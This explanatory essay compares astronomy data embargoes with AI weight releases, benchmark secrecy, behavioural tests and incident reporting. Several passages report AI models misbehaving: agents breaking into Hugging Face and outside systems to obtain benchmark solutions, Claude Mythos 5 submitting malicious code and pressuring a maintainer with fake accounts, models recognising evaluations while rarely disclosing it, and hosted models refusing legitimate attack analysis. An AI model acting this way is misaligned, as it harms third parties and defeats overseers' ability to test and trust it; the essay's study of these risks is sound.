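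The 80-hour schedule has had little public testing. In early November 2026, Rubin Observatory listed alerts and asteroid data among its rapid products but not the full images from each night. O'Mullane and colleagues said in 2023 that the observatory had consulted scientists and expected the delay to have no significant effect on most research. This is plausible because the alerts cover most of what astronomers need to know quickly. But the funding agencies can ask Rubin to hold particular images longer, and it isn't clear how often they will.

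### Why 80 hours is enough for a satellite

The delay works because the sensitive information goes out of date. An image shows where a satellite was, and spy satellites often change course. Andersen writes that not even the best astronomers could work out a satellite's present position from a trail in a three-day-old picture. This may be slightly overstated, since a satellite that hadn't changed course would be easier to find again. But the government can move its satellites, so it has some control over how quickly the information goes out of date.

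The government also doesn't need complete secrecy. In a radio interview published by KBIA (2024), Andersen accepted that other countries' intelligence agencies might be able to see the satellites anyway. He thought publishing the images still added to the risk, because "every astronomer everywhere" would have them, not just a foreign agency. AI developers face a similar question about how much risk a public release adds when a few well-resourced groups can already build a model like theirs.

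A model's abilities don't expire in the same way. A model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen will still be able to do so after 80 hours or ten years. Waiting might make the release safer, but only if other people use the time to prepare.

Hacking comes closest to the satellite case. Suppose a model has found a flaw in a web browser. Once the browser's developers have fixed the flaw and people have installed the update, knowing about it is much less useful to an attacker. A short delay could therefore make sense for publishing a list of flaws, but it makes less sense for the weights, because a model that found one flaw can be used to look for others, including in software that nobody has written yet.

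Rubin can also remove sensitive satellite detections from its alert stream without damaging the rest, because each is a separate item. A dangerous ability is harder to remove from a model because it is spread through the weights and often overlaps with useful abilities. Filtering the training data is more like the masking at Pan-STARRS, which removed a wide margin around anything suspicious and lost a lot of good data.

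The Pan-STARRS team could undo its masking because it had kept the original images. A developer that filters out too much training data can likewise correct the mistake if it keeps the removed documents and trains a later model on them. But if it filters too little and publishes the weights, it can't remove the knowledge from copies that others have downloaded. This is a good reason to start with a heavily filtered model and restore material gradually, as tests show which parts are safe to include.

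## When does a delay before release reduce harm?

The Sloan survey could keep its data from outsiders until the release date because nobody else had it. An outsider who didn't want to wait would have needed a comparable telescope and several years of observing. An AI developer can also choose a release date, but the delay stops protecting anyone once the people the developer is worried about have a substitute. The developer has little control over when that happens.

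In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats a delayed release as a race between attackers and defenders and works out when the delay helps the defenders win.

### Who has to wait?

Commey considers a developer that has already trained a model useful for both attack and defence. It has four options:

- keep the weights private and offer only controlled access
- give selected defenders a head start, then release the weights
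- release the weights immediately, with safeguards
- release the weights immediately, with minimal restrictions

Three groups might use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can remove the safeguards if the developer releases the weights, or look for a substitute if it withholds them. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who look after software and computer systems.

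A sophisticated adversary might steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, download a rival's model, or train a copy on the original's answers (distillation). Commey combines the chances of all these into one rate, λ_S, and gives defenders a separate rate, λ_D. If a rate λ is constant, the average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

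The next step is to work out how much time each group can expect to spend with the capability while the developer withholds its model. Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ. The expected discounted time is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Discounted time with the capability increases with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. With Commey's values and a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90.

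Whether the developer should release the weights depends on the opportunists as well as on whether λ_S > λ_D. By time t, a release has added qe^(−λt) to a group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group. If q = 1 for every group, then after a year the release has added 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders, and almost 1 for opportunists, who had little chance of getting a substitute. The model might also be much more useful for attack than for defence, and nobody can recall the copies if the decision turns out badly.

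Treating the two rates as independent is also a problem. If a rival publishes comparable weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. Attackers then need another advantage to be faster, such as a willingness to steal or break the terms of service. There are signs of both. Propelex, a security vendor, mentions that a group of Discord users got unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected the Chinese company Z.ai of distilling two American models to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and neither report shows how common such cases are.

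Defenders may also be slow to use a public release. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which a small hospital is unlikely to have.

Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders responding to an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the company's staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The agent was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that releasing more weights would have prevented the attack.

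Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window gives a defender a head start if the defender's protection is working before the public release and before a sophisticated adversary has a substitute. Suppose defenders finish their protections at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years.

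To find the chance of success, divide the window into very short slices of time. The chance that the defender finishes in the slice at time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up all the slices gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ_S)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the defender's chance of winning the race if there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

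For example, if μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline, the average defender needs almost five months. If λ_S = 3, the average adversary needs four. This value of λ_S comes from estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and is much higher than Commey's baseline of 0.95. At these rates, a three-month window works about 34% of the time, and an 11-day window, like the gap between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, works about 7%.

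The result depends heavily on how fast the defenders are. Here is the same calculation for three speeds, keeping λ_S at 3:

| Length of window | Defenders average 2 weeks (μ = 26) | Defenders average 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | Defenders average 2 years (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 52% | 7% | 1% |
| 3 months | 90% | 34% | 8% |
| 6 months | 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 1 year | 90% | 45% | 14% |

Extending the delay from six months to a year barely reduces harm, because by then the adversary usually has a substitute. Helping defenders work faster reduces harm much more. A developer with a fixed budget may do better to pay people to install fixes than to delay the release for another six months.

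The formula assumes that an adversary is equally likely to get a substitute on any given day. This assumption fits theft better than it fits waiting for a rival to train a model. If the substitute always arrived after exactly four months, the three-month window would work 46% of the time instead of 34%. The 11-day window would still work only 7% of the time, since most defenders would barely have started.

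The test for success is also strict, because a defender who finishes the day after an adversary gets a substitute counts as a failure, even though they may be safe from then on. On the other hand, Commey leaves out the possibility that fixes fail or that selected defenders leak the model. The formula is therefore better for comparing windows than for predicting how much harm one will prevent.

### Comparing the four policies

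Commey compares the four policies by adding up the benefits of access, the continuing harm from misuse, and one-off losses, such as those from being unable to recall the weights. With the baseline values, the best choice is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. But the calculation capped the window at two years, and Commey warns against treating a result so close to the cap as a recommendation.

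Commey then varied 13 of the inputs together, using 2,048 different settings. Each policy came out best somewhere:

| Policy | Share of settings where it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the range of values that Commey allowed for each input, so they aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded release was best in 33.4%.

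The amount of opportunistic misuse made a particularly large difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of settings in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. In these results, how many ordinary criminals would start using a model matters at least as much as whether foreign governments will get something similar anyway, which arguments for release often stress.

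The simulation also assumes that open weights bring larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and local control, than controlled access does. Commey varied the size of this advantage but not the order of the policies, and calls the ordering the most consequential structural assumption. Readers who doubt the ordering have reason to be wary of the high score for safeguarded release.

Another limitation is that Commey's simulation takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, so a developer can't use it to work out how much to worry about a small chance that its model helps someone start a pandemic. Commey presents the work as a guide to what developers should measure. Most of those things remain unmeasured, but there is some evidence on two of them: how soon a substitute appears and how fast defenders work.

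### How far do open models trail?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. Using this index, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The previous October, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

Mozilla estimated a similar gap, about 4.4 months, from data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Hugging Face put the gap at two to five months in its autumn 2026 report, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Open source*.

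How far open models appear to lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an online post, compares results on 17 benchmarks. The gap was roughly four to six months on the nine with public data and eight to ten months on the eight with private data. Test questions appearing in training data could explain part of the difference, as could developers concentrating on well-known tests. Either way, public benchmarks may understate how far behind substitutes are.

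The most relevant estimates for a defender-first window in computer security are those of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and got as far on a 32-step attack as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3.

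Other testers thought GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier. According to Axios, Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier. These findings can all be true, because a model may be good enough to replace a leading model at finding flaws but still be unable to carry out a long attack.

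Slower adversaries only slightly improve the chance that a short window works. For a three-month window, the chance is 34% if adversaries take four months on average, 38% if they take six and a half, and 40% if they take nine. The main problem is that most defenders don't finish within three months.

Commey also warns that the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long an adversary needs to get a substitute. A thief could get one much sooner, and someone without the right hardware could take longer. Price matters too, especially for opportunists. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with one of the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was also less capable.

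After a sudden improvement in closed models, past gaps may be a poor guide to how long open models will take to catch up. AISI saw such an improvement in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its results don't predict when open models will match them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

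One rival was already much closer than that. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 as available to customers from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced its early-access programme for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so it was a less convenient substitute for an attacker than open weights, but a developer planning an early-access window should allow for hosted rivals as well as open ones.

Open-weight developers can also briefly delay a release. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 while it finished its safety work. Whether such a delay helps defenders depends on what they can do before the weights are released.

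### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April, is the largest test so far of a defender-first window. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The project started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic said in June that it was adding about 150 more.

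The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, counted more than 10,000 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. This is good evidence that early access can lead to fixes when an organisation controls its own code and has staff to work on it.

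By October the total was far higher. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. The count came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher. The article doesn't give the number of flaws the partners had fixed, which matters most for judging the window.

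More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduces a flaw, checks how serious it is and writes a report. The maintainers then design and release a fix, which users then have to install.

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real, although only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

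Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. If so, it is too low, because the 455 flaws still waiting for a fix would raise it.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of its open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compares the ledger's figures at two dates:

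| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Only about 0.6% of the findings were marked as fixed by November, but this understates the maintainers' response because they hadn't heard about most of the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still waiting for a fix. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about, and many of the reports were recent.

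The ledger probably misses some fixes too. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Even so, progress was slow, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months while it gained nearly 12,000 findings.

Anthropic was responsible for part of the delay. In October it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them in bulk, and launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves.

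This shifts the work without necessarily reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

The growing number of duplicates is harder to interpret. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding stays unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. That would help users, but it would also suggest that attackers could find the same flaws. Some of the duplicates may just be repeat reports, since the number rose while Anthropic was sending reports in bulk.

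It isn't clear how many attacks Glasswing prevented. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The fixes may have arrived in time, or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. There was no similar group of organisations without early access to compare with the partners. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details.

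Defenders can also fix many flaws with models that are already public. Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. This suggests that how quickly flaws get fixed depends more on who is responsible for the software than on having the newest model.

Mozilla's experience is closer to the first column of the table of defender speeds, while many volunteer maintainers are closer to the last. A single delay for everyone would therefore be long enough for some defenders and far too short for others.

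Glasswing also tests only part of what Commey calls a defender-first policy. That policy ends with the release of the weights, whereas Anthropic planned to follow early access with a general release of hosted models, once it had strong enough safeguards. The Hacker News describes an intermediate step from October, in which security teams can apply for three levels of access. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the most basic level of access and none for teams approved to carry out simulated attacks.

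### The precedent of delayed disclosure

Security researchers faced a similar problem long before Glasswing. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it at once, which warns users but also helps attackers, or tell the software's maker privately and wait. The usual compromise is to publish 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. Thinking Machines compares Glasswing to this practice.

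In 2008 Arora, Telang and Xu worked out how long disclosure of a software flaw should be delayed to benefit society as a whole the most. Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure. An adversary getting a substitute corresponds to an attacker independently finding the flaw, and defenders deploying their protection corresponds to the software maker issuing a fix.

But the usual 90-day deadline looks too short for the number of flaws that AI can find. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software. More than 90 days later, on 8 September, its ledger listed only 202 fixes for flaws of any severity. Even if the ledger is missing some fixes, many of the flaws probably remained unfixed after the deadline.

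A disclosure deadline also puts pressure on the one organisation that can fix the flaw, because it will look bad if it does nothing. With a model release deadline, the pressure falls on everyone who might be attacked, most of whom have no particular flaw to fix and may not know about the deadline.

Users remain at risk until they install a published security fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could use published fixes for Firefox to work out how to attack users who hadn't yet received the update. A delay that ends when fixes are ready, but before people have installed them, could therefore end at a particularly bad time.

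Commey therefore recommends tying the end of a window to practical results, such as tested fixes and protected systems. Sloan's planners similarly started counting their delay only once the data were good enough. But Sloan's data stayed exclusive however long the checking took, whereas attackers could find a substitute for an AI model before slow defenders finish. After that, further delay can still keep the model from opportunists, but also from the defenders who weren't selected.

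## Can evaluation data be released in increments?

Evaluation data looks better suited to the Sloan pattern than weights are, but the term covers several things that hold up very differently after publication:

- ordinary test questions, such as maths problems and programming tasks
- hazardous test questions, which measure whether a model could help someone do something like grow a virus or break into a network
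- transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test
- summary results and incident reports, which describe scores and failures, usually without the full records behind them

A developer could reasonably publish a model's scores on launch day and keep the hazardous questions private for good.

### How publication uses up a question

Developers train models on text from the internet, so once a test question is online, the next model may remember the answer. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known example of this contamination. In August 2024, OpenAI published this set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a project's code from before a bug was fixed, along with a description of the bug, and has to write its own fix, which must pass tests it can't see. Developers used the benchmark widely until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting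 scores on it and advised other companies to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a contamination check in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of another after GPT-5 gave it only the problem's ID.

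Faults in the hidden tests made these memories more valuable. The tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A model without that memory could write a good fix and still fail the tests.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of that gain could be real progress.

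Publishing SWE-bench Verified in instalments would have done little to keep its questions out of training data, because the bugs and their fixes were already on public websites. Staged release can protect a question only if its author wrote it for the test and kept it offline.

### Three ways of holding questions back

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. The latest version consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the aim and how to achieve it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet. It keeps another 55 for a prize competition and shares those with very few partners.

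ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation later made more tasks private than public because it believed that leading models had learned the format of its earlier tests. When it gave Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or explaining that each number stood for a colour, the model's reasoning still used the right colours.

A developer can exploit public examples without seeing the private questions. It can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the results. The foundation thinks this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what the private set might contain, so it made the private games different from the public ones.

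Publishing a test gradually is a problem because each batch reveals something about the questions still to come. Astronomers benefit when the first part of a sky map is typical of the rest, but test designers may prefer to publish an atypical part, even though it gives outsiders a poorer idea of what the test measures.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original maths problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Its release scheme is simpler. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 12 of the 338 problems are public, and the scores on Epoch AI's site come from the private ones unless otherwise noted. The public problems show people what the test is like. Epoch AI has set no date for releasing the rest.

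LiveBench is the only one of the three with a rolling timetable. It has about 1,000 questions, many based on recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. *LiveBench* (2024) describes replacing an average of one-sixth of the questions in each monthly update, so the whole test turns over in about six months. The newest questions stay private for a month. Early updates were a little slower. The second replaced 132 questions, and at that rate a complete turnover would take nearly eight months.

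| Test | Public questions | Private questions | What changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 110 | A new version of ARC-AGI about once a year |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 326 | Corrections, but no scheduled release |
| LiveBench | About 833 | About 167 | About a sixth replaced each month |

LiveBench relies more on new questions than on secrecy. A model that finished training in March can't have memorised a question written in April, even if the question is public by the time of the test. The drawback is that scores from January and July come from different questions. Anyone comparing them needs to know which edition each score came from, much as astronomers need to know which Sloan release a result came from.

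### How quickly a test runs out

A tester who starts with 1,000 private questions and publishes 200 every quarter will have 200 private questions left after a year and none three months later.

The scores become less reliable well before the questions run out. If a model would get a proportion p of all such questions right, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This is roughly how far the score is likely to be from p because of the particular questions chosen. For a model that gets half of them right:

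| Quarters since the start | Private questions left | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 800 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 600 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.5 |

Releasing the first batch reduces the tester's precision very little, but releasing the fourth reduces it by a full point. If one model scores 50% and another 55% on 1,000 questions, the tester can be fairly confident that the second is better. With 200 questions, the gap could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions helps, since neither can get an easier set, but doesn't remove the problem.

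Writing 200 new questions each quarter would keep the private set at its original size. That is practical if the questions come from recent news articles, but much less so if each one takes a mathematician days to devise. The hardest part of FrontierMath has only 41 private problems, so the standard error of a model's score can be as high as 7.8 points. Publishing 20 of those problems would raise that maximum to almost 11 points.

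A release schedule therefore has little benefit for a small, expensive test until its owner is ready to retire it, but if a test is large and has a steady supply of new questions, its owner can keep releasing data on a schedule indefinitely.

### Who can see the private questions?

A company can have access to test questions that are withheld from the public, even when its own models are tested on them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

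OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally, according to an Epoch AI statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Even without training on them, a company could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which its rivals couldn't do. Sloan also gives early access to institutions that pay, but the main effect is that their scientists publish first. Giving a developer early access to a test makes it a less trustworthy measure of that developer's models.

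ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but gives donors no special access to its private questions. However, it can't test a hosted model without sending the questions to someone else's servers. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the questions, and it doesn't let the models search the web, since a search could leak a question. It acknowledges that some questions may leak over time, which is why it calls this set "semi-private". A tester with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without sending the questions anywhere.

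ARC Prize also checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the gap between the scores narrows, models may have seen some of the semi-private questions. This works only if the testers know how difficult the sets were to begin with. In its April paper on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. The foundation can annul suspicious results and ban companies from future tests, but a gap this hard to interpret would be weak evidence for doing so.

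Testers may also have to protect the answers from the model itself. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were trying to get the solution to a benchmark, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that a model under test at AISI ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in the earlier version of FrontierMath and removed 12 more, for a total of 42%. The public had been able to see only 12 of the 350.

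Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the mistakes, though. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them were faulty, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem in OpenAI's audit, and few outsiders would do that much work unpaid. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

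Releasing questions when they are retired is a good compromise. The tester loses little, and outsiders can check whether the old scores measured what people thought they did.

### Hazardous questions

A virology test might describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Experts can often answer such questions from experience they have never written down. One answer probably wouldn't help an attacker much, but a few hundred, with explanations, could serve as a troubleshooting guide. Publishing them would also make them available as training data, so later models could learn the dangerous knowledge the test was meant to detect.

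Some test authors avoid this problem by asking about related but safer knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on biology questions from WMDP, a public set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed sensitive material before publishing the set. This makes the test easy to share, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon.

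Other authors keep the questions themselves private. Götting and colleagues (2025) described the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, and reported how models performed on it, but did not publish the full set of questions.

Delaying publication can make a hacking question safer if it involves a real software flaw that people fix in the meantime, but a question about growing a virus stays just as useful to an attacker. The owner of a virology test could still release it in stages to wider groups, starting with a few trusted testers, but setting a date for public release would make little sense.

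Developers want a high score on a maths benchmark, but a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge makes it easier to justify a release. A developer that had the questions could train its model to refuse them or get them wrong, while leaving most of the underlying knowledge in place. It is therefore especially important that someone other than the developer holds at least some of the questions.

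### Tests that a model can recognise

Some tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave, for example by sabotaging its work or lying about a mistake. These tests have no answer key to memorise, but they can still fail if the model recognises it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

AI models now very commonly consider the possibility that they are being evaluated. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The finding accompanies AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

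A model that considers whether it is being evaluated doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic has looked at this more directly by having AI systems examine a model's internal activity for signs of awareness and judge whether it influenced the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these systems found such an influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post complains that Anthropic has said little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

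Models also don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers therefore need access to a model's internal workings as well as its written reasoning. They could then try to suppress the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes.

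Publishing behavioural tests could make them easier for models to recognise, because descriptions of the tests and transcripts of models taking them can enter later models' training data. Nobody seems to have measured how much of models' current ability to recognise tests comes from published material. A model might also recognise a test because the scenario is artificial or an opportunity to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. But Gemini 3's familiarity with ARC's colours shows that a model can learn a test's format well enough to recognise it without being told.

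Delaying release doesn't help much with behavioural tests, because a retired test still resembles the tests that replace it. Delay is more useful for maths problems, because once a tester has retired one, it no longer matters whether models know the answer.

OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks and adding canary strings, distinctive text that lets developers find a file and leave it out of their training data. Both would be sensible for behavioural tests too, but a canary string works only if developers look for it. The safest approach is probably to publish the method and a few examples, and to share the full scenarios only with vetted researchers.

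### Transcripts and outside reviewers

A transcript of a behavioural test usually reveals the test. It may also contain working attack methods or personal details about people the model has interacted with. A developer can publish a summary instead, but readers then have to trust the developer's choice of what to include.

Anthropic has partly addressed this by showing fuller versions of its risk reports to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Each review was tied to a dated version, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could tell which text METR was assessing.

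A later review shows how much the withheld material can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's intentions was low. They thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

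Someone who read only the public report could therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving the examples out, but a redacted summary can mislead even when everything in it is true.

The reviewers weren't completely independent either. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them from publishing it. It did neither, and they say that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

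The terms were better the following month for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR saw extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say that information had been redacted and whether it was important to the findings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

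A useful rule for any staged release of transcripts is to tell readers when something important is missing. A developer can then keep dangerous details private without implying that the public version is complete.

### Incident reports

Incident reports are the best fit for scheduled release after a delay. The delay gives people time to warn anyone affected, fix the weakness and check the facts. Publishing a report doesn't make it less accurate, because it records something that has already happened. The writers may still need to leave out attack methods, but they can usually describe an incident without them.

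AISI released one set of findings in roughly this way. In July 2026 it discovered that models had taken unauthorised actions against real people during its hacking tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI published an incident report on 4 August with the basic facts and its immediate response. The fuller investigation, AISI (2026), followed 80 days later, on 23 October, and covered why the model had behaved that way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out the same day, so readers could compare the two accounts.

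Publishing in steps also lets a developer correct its first account. On 30 July Anthropic described three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

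The fourth incident dated from January, so the people affected had waited at least seven months to hear about it. A publication schedule can't shorten that kind of delay, because it applies only after someone notices the incident. Developers also need to search their records regularly and warn those affected immediately, rather than in the next scheduled report.

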